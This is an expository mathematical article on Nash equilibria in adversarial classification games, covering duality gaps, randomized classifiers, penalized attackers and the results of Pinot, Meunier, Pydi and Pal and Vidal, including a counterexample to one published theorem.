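# Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Classification Games and the Role of Randomized Classifiers

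## The game between a classifier and an attacker with a perturbation budget

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, and an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. A typical case is a photograph of a dog that the classifier labels as a cat after changes too small for a person to see. Attackers and defenders adapt to each other, so researchers often treat the problem as a game between two players. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance. The game is zero-sum because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses from each error.

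A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Published theorems about whether one exists can look contradictory because they concern different games. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that no equilibrium exists when both players choose deterministically, and that for any deterministic classifier, some partly random classifier performs better in the worst case. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that a deterministic equilibrium does exist. Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for moving points, while Pydi and Jog do not. Other results in this literature differ in which classifiers the defender may use, how many classes there are, and which loss the defender minimizes, so distinguishing them requires exact definitions.

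### Data, budget and risk

The data are pairs (x, y) of an input x and its true label y, drawn from a probability distribution P. A deterministic classifier f assigns one label f(x) to each input. The 0–1 loss is 1 when f(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss of f, called its ordinary risk, is its error rate.

The attacker has a perturbation budget ε and may replace x by any x′ whose distance d(x, x′) from x is at most ε. For images the distance is often the largest change to any single color value. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The adversarial risk of f is the expected loss when the worst point within reach replaces every input:

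Rε(f) = E[ sup over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over pairs drawn from P, sup (the supremum) is the least upper bound, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Rε(f) is the share of the data that lies within distance ε of a point where f gives the wrong label. In Euclidean space, the formula is well defined for any Lebesgue-measurable decision region.

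In this formula, x′ keeps the label of the original point, even if it lies where another class is more common. A classifier with no ordinary errors can therefore have a positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog note that with two classes, zero adversarial risk is possible only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

A randomized classifier assigns to each input a probability distribution over labels and draws its answer from it. The kind that matters most below is a mixture, which draws a deterministic classifier f from a given family according to a distribution μ and returns that classifier's label. Its adversarial risk is

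Rε(μ) = E[ sup over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of Pr{f(x′) ≠ y} ], with f drawn from μ.

For other randomized classifiers the formula is the same, with the probability that the label drawn at x′ differs from y.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Half of the data are negative and lie at 0 on the real line. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and +1. The perturbation budget is ε = 1. The defender has two classifiers, f₁ and f₂. Classifier f₁ labels points left of −1/2 positive and all others negative, while f₂ labels points right of 1/2 positive and all others negative. Without an attacker, f₁ misclassifies the positives at +1 and f₂ misclassifies those at −1, so each errs on a quarter of the data.

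Both f₁ and f₂ have adversarial risk 1. Against f₁, the attacker moves the negatives from 0 to −1 and the positives from −1 to 0, and f₁ already misclassifies the positives at +1. The same argument applies to f₂ by symmetry. If the defender instead chooses between f₁ and f₂ with a fair coin, the attacker can still make every positive misclassified by moving it to 0, where both classifiers answer "negative". But f₁ and f₂ never misclassify a negative at the same point, so the attacker's best move against a negative succeeds with probability 1/2. The adversarial risk is therefore 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

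The improvement from 1 to 3/4 depends on the family of classifiers available to the defender. A constant classifier that always answers "positive" errs on exactly the negatives, whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. If the family includes this classifier, randomizing with the coin does not help the defender.

### The attacker as a map and as a coupling

Pinot and colleagues describe an attack as a map for each label. The attacker moves an input x with label y to the place φ(x, y), which must lie within ε of x. The moved points form a new data distribution, and the risk under attack is the ordinary error rate of f on it:

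R(f, φ) = E[ 1{f(φ(x, y)) ≠ y} ]

A map sends all the mass that starts at one point with one label to the same place, so in the three-point example all the negatives must move in the same direction. Meunier and colleagues remove this restriction with couplings. A coupling of the original data distribution P and the moved distribution Q is a joint distribution whose marginals are P and Q. Their attacker may choose any Q for which some coupling with P preserves every label and moves no mass farther than ε, so it can send half of the negatives left and half right.

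An attacker who can spread the mass at a data point over several perturbations does no better against a fixed mixture of classifiers than one who must move it all to a single point. Let μ be the mixture, (x, y) a labeled point, and g(x′) the probability that a classifier drawn from μ gives x′ a label other than y. Spreading the mass at x over the ball of radius ε makes the error probability an average of g over the ball, which can't exceed the supremum of g there. Moving all the mass to a point where g is largest achieves that supremum. Summed over the data, the best attack of either kind therefore gives Rε(μ). Meunier and colleagues proved this for bounded losses that are upper semicontinuous in the input, which means the loss at a point is never smaller than the limit of losses at nearby points. The 0–1 loss of a classifier built on a continuous score meets this condition if a point exactly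 on the decision boundary counts as an error.

Pydi and Jog compared several definitions of adversarial risk then in use, including one that uses Markov kernels, which are rules for moving each point at random. Maps are a special case of kernels, and the coupling attacker can reach every distribution that kernels produce, so the risk cannot decrease from maps to kernels to couplings. For upper semicontinuous losses, all these risks equal the worst-point formula. With two classes and the 0–1 loss, the proof uses a single map that sends every point within ε of the error region into that region.

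Splitting starts to matter when the attacker has to commit before the defender does.

### Equilibrium, value and duality gap

Write R(μ, Q) for the probability that a classifier drawn from μ errs on a labeled point drawn from Q. The defender wants this number small and the attacker wants it large. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a fixed strategy of the opponent. A pure strategy is one definite choice, which here means a single classifier or a single map. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices. The defender's mixed strategies are the mixtures, and couplings give the attacker the same freedom. A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (μ*, Q*) in which each is a best response to the other:

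R(μ*, Q) ≤ R(μ*, Q*) ≤ R(μ, Q*) for every μ and every Q.

If the defender commits first, the lowest risk they can guarantee is inf sup R, where the infimum (inf, the greatest lower bound) runs over μ and the supremum over Q. This is the lowest adversarial risk in the family. If the attacker commits first, the highest risk they can force is sup inf R. The second number never exceeds the first, a fact known as weak duality, and the proof takes one line. For any μ₀ and Q₀,

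inf over μ of R(μ, Q₀) ≤ R(μ₀, Q₀) ≤ sup over Q of R(μ₀, Q).

The left end does not depend on μ₀ and the right end does not depend on Q₀, so the inequality still holds when the attacker picks the best Q₀ and the defender picks the best μ₀. The difference inf sup − sup inf is the duality gap. When the gap is zero, inf sup and sup inf are equal, and that number is the value of the game.

An equilibrium requires a zero gap and a pair of strategies that attain the two optima. The defender may have only a sequence of mixtures whose risks approach the game's value without reaching it. For this case, Meunier and colleagues define a δ-approximate equilibrium, in which the attacker's strategy is optimal and the defender's adversarial risk is within δ of the risk the attacker can force.

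The defender's optimum also depends on the family of classifiers, since enlarging the family can lower it but not raise it. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) uses the optimum over all measurable randomized classifiers as a benchmark because no trained network can go below it.

### Matching pennies

Suppose an attacker and a defender each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The attacker wins if the coins match, so the defender's risk is 1 on a match and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1 if the defender shows their coin first and 0 if the attacker does, so the gap between pure strategies is 1. No pure equilibrium exists, because in each of the four outcomes the losing player would have done better to turn their coin over. If the defender plays heads with probability p, their worst-case risk is the larger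 of p and 1 − p, which is smallest at p = 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the attacker, so the value of the game with mixed strategies is 1/2.

Unequal stakes make the example more telling. Let the defender's risk be as follows.

| | Attacker plays heads | Attacker plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays heads | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Defender plays tails | 0.2 | 0.8 |

There is still no pure equilibrium. If the defender plays heads, the attacker plays heads, the defender then prefers tails, the attacker switches to tails, and the defender returns to heads. The defender does have a best deterministic strategy, which is heads, with a worst-case risk of 0.6 compared with 0.8 for tails. Playing heads with probability 0.6 lowers the risk to 0.44 whichever side the attacker chooses, and the attacker can keep the risk from falling below 0.44 by using the same probabilities.

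This game has no pure equilibrium, but some deterministic classifier is still optimal among deterministic ones. Such a classifier can fail to exist only if the family is infinite and its risk approaches a lower limit that no classifier attains. Pinot and colleagues conclude from the lack of a pure equilibrium that no deterministic classifier can be more robust than all others against any possible attack. That is right if it means that no classifier is the best reply to every attack, but it does not rule out a deterministic classifier with the lowest adversarial risk.

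A game can also lack a pure equilibrium when mixing does not help the defender. In a variant of the game with equal stakes, the defender can also stand the coin on its edge, with a risk of 1/2 whatever the attacker does. There is still no pure equilibrium, because the edge is not the best reply to heads or to tails. But the edge guarantees the same risk as a fair coin toss, so an equilibrium can therefore pair a deterministic defender with a random attacker.

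The three-point example, with f₁ and f₂ as the only classifiers, is matching pennies with stakes of 1 and 1/2. The attacker always moves the positives to 0 and has only to guess which way to send the negatives. A right guess gives a risk of 1 and a wrong one 1/2. The gap depends on who may randomize:

| Defender | Attacker | Risk if the defender commits first | Risk if the attacker commits first | Duality gap |
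|---|---|---|---|---|
| one classifier | map | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| mixture | map | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| one classifier | coupling | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| mixture | coupling | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The gap closes only when both players may randomize, so Meunier and colleagues let the attacker use couplings and the defender use mixtures.

### The minimax theorems and what they require

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that a finite zero-sum game has no duality gap once both players may mix. In the notation of MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*, A is the table of payoffs, X and Y are the players' lists of probabilities, and

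max over X of min over Y of XᵀAY = min over Y of max over X of XᵀAY = v,

where v is the value. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended this to infinite sets of strategies. Let the maximizing player choose from a set M and the minimizing player from a set N, both convex and compact. (In a compact set, roughly speaking, strategies cannot drift off toward a limit outside the set.) Suppose the payoff is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in the maximizer's choice, the second condition meaning that the choices which secure at least a given payoff always form a convex set. Suppose the mirror-image conditions hold for the minimizer. Then sup inf = inf sup.

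A corollary of Sion's minimax theorem requires only one player's strategy set to be compact. *Lecture 2. Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem* (Delatte, 2022) gives a version in which that player attains their optimum, while the other may only approach theirs.

A classification game can violate all of these hypotheses, and Pinot and colleagues point out that the theorems of Nash and Sion do not apply to their game. When the input space is continuous, the game is infinite, because the attacker can move a point to infinitely many places and there are infinitely many possible classifiers.

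Convexity fails for pure strategies. The midpoint of two deterministic classifiers is usually a randomized one, which gives each of two labels probability 1/2 where the classifiers disagree. The midpoint of two attack maps is another map, but the risk is not quasi-concave in the attack map. In the three-point example, sending the negatives to −1 works as well against the fair coin as sending them to +1, but the midpoint of these attacks leaves the negatives at 0, where both classifiers are right. Mixed strategies avoid both problems because R(μ, Q) is linear in each of μ and Q.

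Compactness is harder, because without it the minimax equality can fail even in mixed strategies. Suppose each player names a whole number, and the attacker wins if theirs is larger. Whatever distribution the defender commits to, the attacker can name a number that is larger with probability as close to 1 as they like, so inf sup is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender can do the same, so sup inf is 0. A family of neural networks with unbounded weights may lack compactness in a similar way. However, Sion's corollary requires only one side to be compact, and the attacker's set of reachable distributions is compact, since no mass moves farther than ε.

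The remaining condition is continuity, but the 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary. Sion gave an example in which a jump makes the order of play matter. Both players pick a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if the minimizer picks 0 and the maximizer's number is below 1/2, or if the minimizer picks 1 and the maximizer's number is at least 1/2. Otherwise it is 1. A minimizer who knows the maximizer's number can always get 0, while one who has to commit first always gets 1. The sets are compact and convex and the payoff has the required shape, so the difference is due to the jump alone. In classification, it therefore matters how points on the boundary are counted. If they count as errors, the loss jumps in the direction that the theorem allows for the attacker.

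### What the attacker knows

In the formula for Rε(μ), the attacker chooses x′ before f is drawn. The attacker knows every classifier in the mixture and its weight, but not which one will be drawn. If the attacker also saw the draw, they could pick the worst x′ for each f separately, and the risk would be the average of Rε(f) over μ. An average is never below the smallest of its terms, so randomizing could not beat the best deterministic classifier in the family. In the three-point example, the risk would go back up from 3/4 to 1. In practice, the defender has to draw a new classifier for each input, because if they draw once at deployment and keep the result, an attacker who can probe the system faces a deterministic classifier.

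Fenaux and colleagues connect the order of moves to the attacker's access to the model. White-box attackers have the model's parameters, and black-box attackers can query the model. Both react to a finished classifier, as in a Stackelberg game, where a leader moves and a follower replies. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target and builds the perturbation on a substitute model, so the players in effect choose at the same time. The inf sup formula describes the Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. The duality gap measures the advantage of moving second, so when it is zero, the order of moves does not affect the optimal risk.

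In their experiments with nine transfer attacks and 181 image models, the attacker gained by matching the substitute model to the target, as in matching pennies, but the gain was much larger against ordinary targets than against defended ones (those that had been through robust training or a similar defense). On CIFAR-10, attacks built on ordinary substitutes reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49.20 percentage points more, on average, than attacks built on the best-performing defended substitute. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended substitute did better than the ordinary ones, by 4.61 points.

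### Randomized defenses before 2020

Randomized defenses were studied in spam filtering and intrusion detection before the work on image classifiers. Biggio and colleagues proposed adding noise to the decision boundary in 2008, and Colbaugh and Glass found in 2012 that a defender with two equally accurate classifiers should choose between them with equal probability. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) lets the accuracies differ and finds that the best mixture depends on the attack. Against targeted attacks, where the attacker looks for one input that gets past the filter, the defender should still choose with equal probability, however unequal the classifiers. The error after such an attack is 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the probability that the classifiers disagree, so mixing two accurate and therefore similar classifiers gives little protection.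 Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender should mostly use the better classifier. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) studies a detection game with finitely many attack patterns. The game is nonzero-sum because false alarms lower the defender's payoff without affecting the attacker's. But the attacker has no influence on the false-alarm term, so adding it to the attacker's payoff leaves their preferences unchanged and produces an equivalent zero-sum game. In most cases the game has no pure equilibrium, because an attacker who knows a fixed rule can evade it. The defender can restrict the mixture to rules that raise an alarm when the attacker's reward would exceed some threshold, which for ten attack patterns leaves 11 of 1,024 classifiers. Because both players have finitely many strategies, von Neumann's theorem guarantees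 a mixed equilibrium. The theorem is no longer enough when an attacker can move a point anywhere in a ball, since the attacker then has infinitely many strategies.

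## Why pure equilibria fail when attacking has a cost

Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no pure equilibrium, but their result depends on a penalty for the attacker when it moves points. Without the penalty, an equilibrium can be easy to find, and they call it trivial. This equilibrium is still a useful starting point because it includes moves that the attacker would not make under a penalty.

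### An equilibrium with a free attacker

In this example, half of the data are positive, drawn from a Gaussian with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and half are negative, drawn from a Gaussian with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The perturbation budget is ε = 0.5. Without an attacker, the best classifier labels a point positive if it is above 0. It misclassifies positives more than one standard deviation below their mean and negatives more than one above theirs, so its error rate is 0.159.

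If the attacker now moves every positive 0.5 to the left and every negative 0.5 to the right, the two classes become Gaussians with means +0.5 and −0.5, respectively. Positives are still the more common class to the right of 0, so the threshold at 0 is still the classifier's best response. The attack is also a best response to the threshold. A positive can cross 0 only if it starts at 0.5 or below, and the shift moves all of those across. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a pure equilibrium. The risk is 0.309, the share of a Gaussian that lies more than half a standard deviation below its mean.

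The attacker could fool the threshold just as often with far fewer moves. Only the positives between 0 and 0.5 and the negatives between −0.5 and 0, which make up 15% of the data, go from correctly classified to misclassified. Moving the other 85% causes no errors, but it keeps the two classes in proportions that give the classifier no reason to change its rule. If moves carry no penalty, the attacker loses nothing by making these extra ones, but if each move carries a penalty, however small, the attacker would rather not make them.

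### Two ways to charge the attacker

In the game of Pinot and colleagues, the attacker maximizes the error rate after the attack minus a penalty:

R(h, φ) − λ Ω(φ), with 0 < λ < 1.

Here h is the classifier, φ the attack map, Ω the cost of the attack and λ the price per unit of cost. Call this quantity the penalized risk. The paper studies two costs:

- The mass penalty is the share of the data that the attacker moves, Ω(φ) = Pr{φ(x, y) ≠ x}.
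- The norm penalty is the average distance that the attacker moves the data, Ω(φ) = E‖φ(x, y) − x‖.

Both penalties are infinite if the attacker exceeds the budget ε, so they apply in addition to that limit. The mass penalty is meant for a defender who monitors the classifier's failure rate and could notice an attack that raises it too much. The norm penalty follows a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label.

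The game remains zero-sum because the defender has no influence on the penalty and can therefore count it in their own objective. The same reasoning applies to the detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues, with the roles reversed.

The defender may sort points into two classes by the sign of any continuous function g, and a point where g = 0 counts as an error for either class. The paper's only assumption about the data is that both classes have full support, meaning that every open region of the input space, however small, has positive probability under each class.

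### How each player replies

The attacker can decide about each point separately. If the classifier already mislabels a positive point at x, leaving it in place earns the attacker 1, the most any point can earn, and moving it would only add a cost. If the classifier labels x and every point within ε of it as positive, leaving the point in place earns 0 and moving it earns less.

The classifier gets the remaining points right, but they lie within ε of a place where it would get them wrong. Under the mass penalty, moving such a point to any such place earns the attacker 1 − λ, which is positive. Under the norm penalty, the move earns 1 minus λ times the distance, so the attacker picks the nearest such place, which is on the decision boundary. This gain is also positive, because the paper assumes units in which ε ≤ 1. The attacker therefore moves only correctly classified points within ε of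 the boundary, on either side.

If a region labeled positive contains more negatives than positives after the attack, the classifier can lower its error rate by switching the label. Its best response therefore never labels a region against its majority. When the moved data have densities, the best response is the Bayes classifier for those data, which gives each point its more likely label.

Suppose the attacker in the Gaussian example is subject to the mass penalty and responds to the threshold at 0. The attacker moves the positives between 0 and 0.5 to the left by 0.5, moves the negatives between −0.5 and 0 to the right by 0.5, and leaves all other points in place. The interval from 0 to 0.5 now contains only negatives, including those that started there, which the threshold already misclassified, and those that the attacker moved in. The interval from −0.5 to 0 contains only positives.

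The classifier's best response is to reverse its labels in the band, labeling the interval from −0.5 to 0 positive and the interval from 0 to 0.5 negative, and to keep its old labels elsewhere. Its error rate against this attack is 0.067, less than half of the 0.159 that the threshold had with no attacker. The error rate is lower because the attacker moved only the points that could cross the threshold, which separated the classes inside the band.

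The reversed classifier does badly once the attacker replies to it. Its decision boundaries are at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the attacker can fool it on every positive up to 1 and every negative down to −1, which together make up half of the data. These are the error rates before subtracting any penalty:

| | No attack | Best attack on the threshold | Best attack on the reversed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
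| Threshold at 0 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.159 |
| Reversed classifier | 0.217 | 0.067 | 0.500 |

The last two columns have the structure of matching pennies: the attacker wants to attack the classifier that is in use, and the defender wants to use the one that is not under attack. (In the last column, positives always move left and negatives right. The attacker has other equally good attacks on the reversed classifier, and these would change the entry for the threshold.)

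### The proof

The general proof uses the same reasoning for any classifier with a decision boundary. Suppose h and φ form a pure equilibrium. The relevant region is the band on the positive side of the boundary, where h classifies points as positive but the attacker can move them far enough to cause an error.

Because φ is a best response to h, it moves every positive in the band out of the region that h labels positive. It moves no positives into the band, because every positive it moves ends up outside that region. The band therefore contains no positives after the attack.

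The band contains negatives because h already mislabeled the ones that started there, so the attacker left them in place. Full support guarantees that these negatives have positive probability. So h labels the whole band positive, although every point in it is negative. Relabeling even a small ball inside the band as negative would lower the error rate, so h is not a best response to φ. This contradicts the assumption that the pair was an equilibrium.

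The same argument works for both penalties and for any positive λ small enough that attacks in the band give the attacker a net gain. With λ = 0, the first step fails because the attacker is indifferent about moving positives into the band from farther away. The inward shift in the Gaussian example does this, replacing the positives that cross with others that started between 0.5 and 1.

### A case that the theorem should exclude

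The proof relies on a band, which a constant classifier doesn't have. This matters when one class is more likely than the other at every point. Suppose 80% of the data is positive, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and 20% is negative, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both classes have full support, but positives are twice as likely as negatives at 0, and the ratio grows with distance from 0.

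If the attacker moves nothing, the classifier that always answers "positive" is the Bayes classifier for the data, so no other does better. Moving a point cannot change this classifier's answer, so the attacker would incur a penalty and gain nothing. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the other, and the pair is a pure equilibrium with a risk of 0.2 for either penalty and any λ.

Nothing in the paper or its appendix rules this case out. Full support holds, and the constant classifier belongs to the allowed family because it is the sign of the constant function g = 1. The proof assumes that the band is not empty, so the theorem is false as stated, but the repair is small. If the input space is all of ℝᵈ, every non-constant classifier has a boundary, and the proof shows that it can't be part of a pure equilibrium. Against a constant classifier, the attacker moves nothing, and the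 classifier is a best response to the unmoved data exactly when its label is at least as likely as the other everywhere. The penalized game therefore has a pure equilibrium if and only if one class is at least as likely as the other everywhere. The two Gaussians at ±1 don't meet this condition, and neither would any realistic task in which the best guess depends on the input.

The paper also allows the input space to be a part of ℝᵈ, which creates more exceptions. If the space consists of separate pieces more than ε apart, and one class is more likely throughout each piece, the classifier can give each piece its majority label. The attacker cannot move a point from one piece to another, so they again do best by not moving any points.

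The full-support assumption is also restrictive. If all the positives are at +1, all the negatives are at −1, and ε = 0.5, the threshold at 0 makes no errors and no permitted move can cause one. That threshold and an attacker who moves nothing are therefore in equilibrium, whatever the penalty for attacking. Without full support, there may be no data close enough to the decision boundary to attack. It is doubtful that photographs of cats and dogs satisfy the assumption, since it would mean that any image could be a picture of either.

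### What follows for transfer attacks and deterministic defenses

One consequence Pinot and colleagues draw from the theorem is that there is "no free lunch for transferable attacks". They argue that because no pure equilibrium exists, the duality gap is positive, so an attack built to work on every classifier is never optimal against any of them.

The theorem alone does not prove a positive gap, since an equilibrium can also fail to exist because a player has no optimal strategy. Suppose the defender picks a positive whole number n and the risk is 1/n whatever the attacker does. Both orders of play give the value 0, so there is no gap, but there is also no equilibrium because the defender can always lower the risk by picking a larger number. A proof of a positive gap would have to show that both players have optimal strategies in the classification game, or use a separate argument.

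A transferable attack can be optimal against some classifier even if the gap is positive. In matching pennies, the gap between pure strategies is as large as it can be. Committing to heads still guarantees the attacker as much as committing to tails, and heads is the optimal attack on a defender who plays heads. The theorem establishes that, outside the exceptional cases, if an attack is optimal against some classifier, then that classifier is not the best reply to the attack. This may not matter to an attacker who transfers an attack, since the target was usually trained without knowledge of it.

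The duality gap can also be very small. In the Gaussian example with the mass penalty, the threshold at 0 guarantees the defender a penalized risk of at most 0.309 − 0.150λ. An attacker who commits first can use the inward shift, which forces an error rate of at least 0.309 but moves all the mass and so incurs a penalty of λ. The gap is therefore at most 0.85λ, which is less than one percentage point when λ = 0.01. The theorem holds for every λ > 0, but the advantage of moving second disappears as λ goes to zero.

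The other consequence is that no deterministic defense can withstand every attack. In the paper, this is a claim about adversarial training, the method of training a classifier on adversarial examples. If a defender takes the optimal attack φ on the current classifier and trains a new classifier that is a best response to φ, then φ is no longer an optimal attack on the new classifier. This follows wherever the theorem holds. Such a step can turn out badly. In the Gaussian example, it produces the reversed classifier, whose adversarial risk is 0.5 instead of 0.309. The claim is also true in the broader sense that every deterministic classifier makes some errors under attack, but that hardly needs a theorem, because with full support every classifier makes errors even when nobody attacks.

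That is an argument against training on a fixed set of adversarial examples. It is a weaker argument against the usual form of adversarial training, which recomputes the attack as the classifier changes. This training is meant to minimize the risk under the attacker's best reply, and the theorem doesn't give a lower bound on that minimum or show that the training fails to reach it.

### Why a mixture of two classifiers can do better

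If the defender's best reply to an attack on h₁ is to reverse some labels, the defender might do better by reversing them only some of the time. The paper's second theorem is based on this idea. Let h₁ be a deterministic classifier, and let h₂ be a classifier that does better than h₁ against the attacker's best response to h₁. A mixture that uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α has a lower penalized risk than h₁, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture. Under the mass penalty, this holds for every α between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1.

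The theorem describes h₂ as a best response to the attack, which would reverse the labels on both sides of the boundary. The proof reverses them on one side only. Say that h₂ answers "negative" in the band on the positive side and agrees with h₁ everywhere else. The condition on α comes from checking what the attacker can now earn from each group of points:

- Negatives in the band used to earn the attacker 1 without a move. They now earn α, because h₂ gets them right. The attacker might be able to make both classifiers wrong by moving them deeper into the positive region, but that earns only 1 − λ, which is less than α.
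- Negatives just across the boundary used to earn 1 − λ when the attacker pushed them into the band. The push now succeeds with probability α, so it earns α − λ.
- Positives in the band still earn 1 − λ when the attacker moves them across the boundary, where both classifiers are wrong. Leaving them in place would earn 1 − α, which is less because α > λ.
- Positives beyond the band were out of reach. The attacker can now move some of them into the band and fool h₂, but this succeeds only with probability 1 − α and costs λ. Since α > 1 − λ, it isn't worth doing.

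The defender gains on both groups of negatives and loses nothing on the positives. The result on the positives depends on the cost of attacking. Adding h₂ to the mixture gives the attacker new opportunities, but the defender keeps the weight of h₂ low enough that the cost of exploiting them exceeds the attacker's gain.

An earlier draft of the paper allowed any α above (1 + λ)/2, which is not enough to deter attacks on the positives beyond the band when λ is small. The draft therefore also required that the data contain no more of these positives than positives in the band. The final version drops this requirement and restricts α instead.

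Because the norm penalty is small for short moves, a positive just beyond the band could enter it with almost no penalty. The proof therefore relabels a narrower strip, which stops at a distance δ from the inner edge of the band. Points that were out of reach then have to move at least δ to exploit h₂, and α has to exceed both 1 − λδ and λ(ε − δ). With λ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the first bound is 0.875, so h₂ must have a weight below one eighth.

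In the Gaussian example, h₁ is the threshold at 0. Relabeling the interval from 0 to 0.5 as negative makes h₂ the threshold at 0.5. Under the mass penalty with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the penalized risk falls from 0.234 for h₁ to 0.185 for the mixture, and the error rate under the attacker's best reply falls from 0.309 to 0.260. The attacker could fool h₂ on the positives between 0.5 and 1 but doesn't try, because the 40% chance of success is less than the penalty of 0.5.

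An attacker with no attack cost would take that chance, and the same mixture then has an adversarial risk of 0.317, slightly worse than the 0.309 of the threshold alone. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two classes, for any randomized classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. The second theorem doesn't conflict with this result, which assumes an attacker with no attack cost. In this example, the construction gives an improvement of 0.121 · (1 − α), and 1 − α must be less than λ, so at λ = 0.01 the improvement is at most about 0.001.

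The second theorem has the same exception as the first. When one class is more likely everywhere, the constant classifier's penalized risk equals the share of the rarer class. Every classifier, randomized or not, has at least that much risk even if the attacker does nothing, so no mixture can beat the constant classifier. Outside this exception, each deterministic classifier is beaten by some mixture, but the mixture may differ from one classifier to the next. The theorem guarantees a single mixture that beats them all only if some deterministic classifier attains the lowest penalized risk of any deterministic classifier, since the theorem can then be applied to that one.

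To illustrate the trade-off, Pinot and colleagues draw a small set of points around a straight boundary and count the successful attacks: 8 against the original classifier, 7 after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average against a mixture with equal weights. The earlier draft starts from 10 attacks. Adversarial training prevents 7 and creates 4, which leaves 7. Against the mixture, the 10 old attacks and 3 new ones each succeed half of the time, for an average of 6.5. The picture is only loosely connected to the theorem. It counts attacks without subtracting their cost, and it uses α = 1/2, while the theorem requires α to be greater than the larger of λ and 1 − λ, which is always at least 1/2. On images, the paper's trained mixtures resisted attacks better than a single adversarially trained classifier, but they did worse than one under the stronger attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of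 Randomized Ensembles*.

The paper leaves open whether the penalized game has an equilibrium when both players may randomize. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) answered a large part of this question in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. In their game, the defender may use any measurable randomized classifier, the attacker may split the mass at a point, and there may be any number of classes. They proved that the duality gap is zero for every attack cost that meets some mild conditions, chiefly that the cost of a move never exceeds the limit of the costs of moves that approach it. Both penalties meet these conditions. The mass penalty is discontinuous, since it is λ for even the smallest move and 0 for no move, but the condition allows a cost to drop at the limit.

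## Pure equilibria with linear and locally linear classifiers

With a penalized attacker, no pure equilibrium exists because the defender can always relabel a region that the attacker has emptied. A defender with fewer options may be unable to do that. Two papers restrict the defender, let the attacker move points without penalty, and prove that a pure equilibrium exists. In one, the defender can only add the same vector to every input of a fixed classifier. In the other, the defender chooses the weights of a linear classifier.

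### A defender who adds one vector to every input

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, start from a fixed two-class classifier that labels x by the sign of a function f. The attacker adds a perturbation a(x) that can depend on x, and the defender adds the same vector v at every point. Both have Euclidean length at most ε. The classifier then labels x + a(x) + v. The attacker's utility is +1 if this label differs from the sign of f(x) and −1 otherwise, and the defender's utility is the negative of the attacker's. The paper treats the sign of f(x) as the true label, so the classifier makes no errors when neither player changes the input.

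Pal and Vidal keep v constant because the defender receives the perturbed input without knowing the original point or its label, and because many real defenses apply the same processing step to every input.

The paper also replaces f near each data point x by its linear approximation,

f_L(x′) = f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(x′ − x),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which f increases fastest. The two perturbations together can move a point by 2ε, so the approximation gives the right labels if the decision boundary is flat within 2ε of every data point. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, with boundaries made of flat pieces. For these, Pal and Vidal require that no data lie within 2ε of a place where two pieces meet.

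### Robust sets

The robust set R(x) contains every v that protects the point x against all permitted attacks. To find it, write s for the sign of f(x). The point keeps its label if

s · f_L(x + a + v) = |f(x)| + s∇f(x)ᵀv + s∇f(x)ᵀa

is not negative, counting a tie in the defender's favor. Only the last term depends on the attack. Since a has length at most ε, that term is never below −ε‖∇f(x)‖, and an attack straight against the gradient attains this value. Therefore

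R(x) = { v : ‖v‖ ≤ ε and |f(x)| + s∇f(x)ᵀv − ε‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 0 }.

The second condition describes a half-space, so R(x) is the part of a ball that lies on one side of a plane. That condition requires v to leave the point on its own side of the boundary and at least ε from it. Any v in the ball does this if the point starts at least 2ε from the boundary, and v = 0 does it if the point starts at least ε away.

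Under Pal and Vidal's formula, R(x) is never empty, because moving a point by ε directly away from the boundary always leaves it at least ε from the boundary. The formula therefore excludes the points they discuss that no v can protect. The defender's difficulty is that different points may need different vectors.

### The attacker's dominant strategy

The attack that attains the minimum is

a(x) = −ε s∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

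which is known as the fast gradient method. It comes from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, whose version limits the change to each coordinate instead of the total length.

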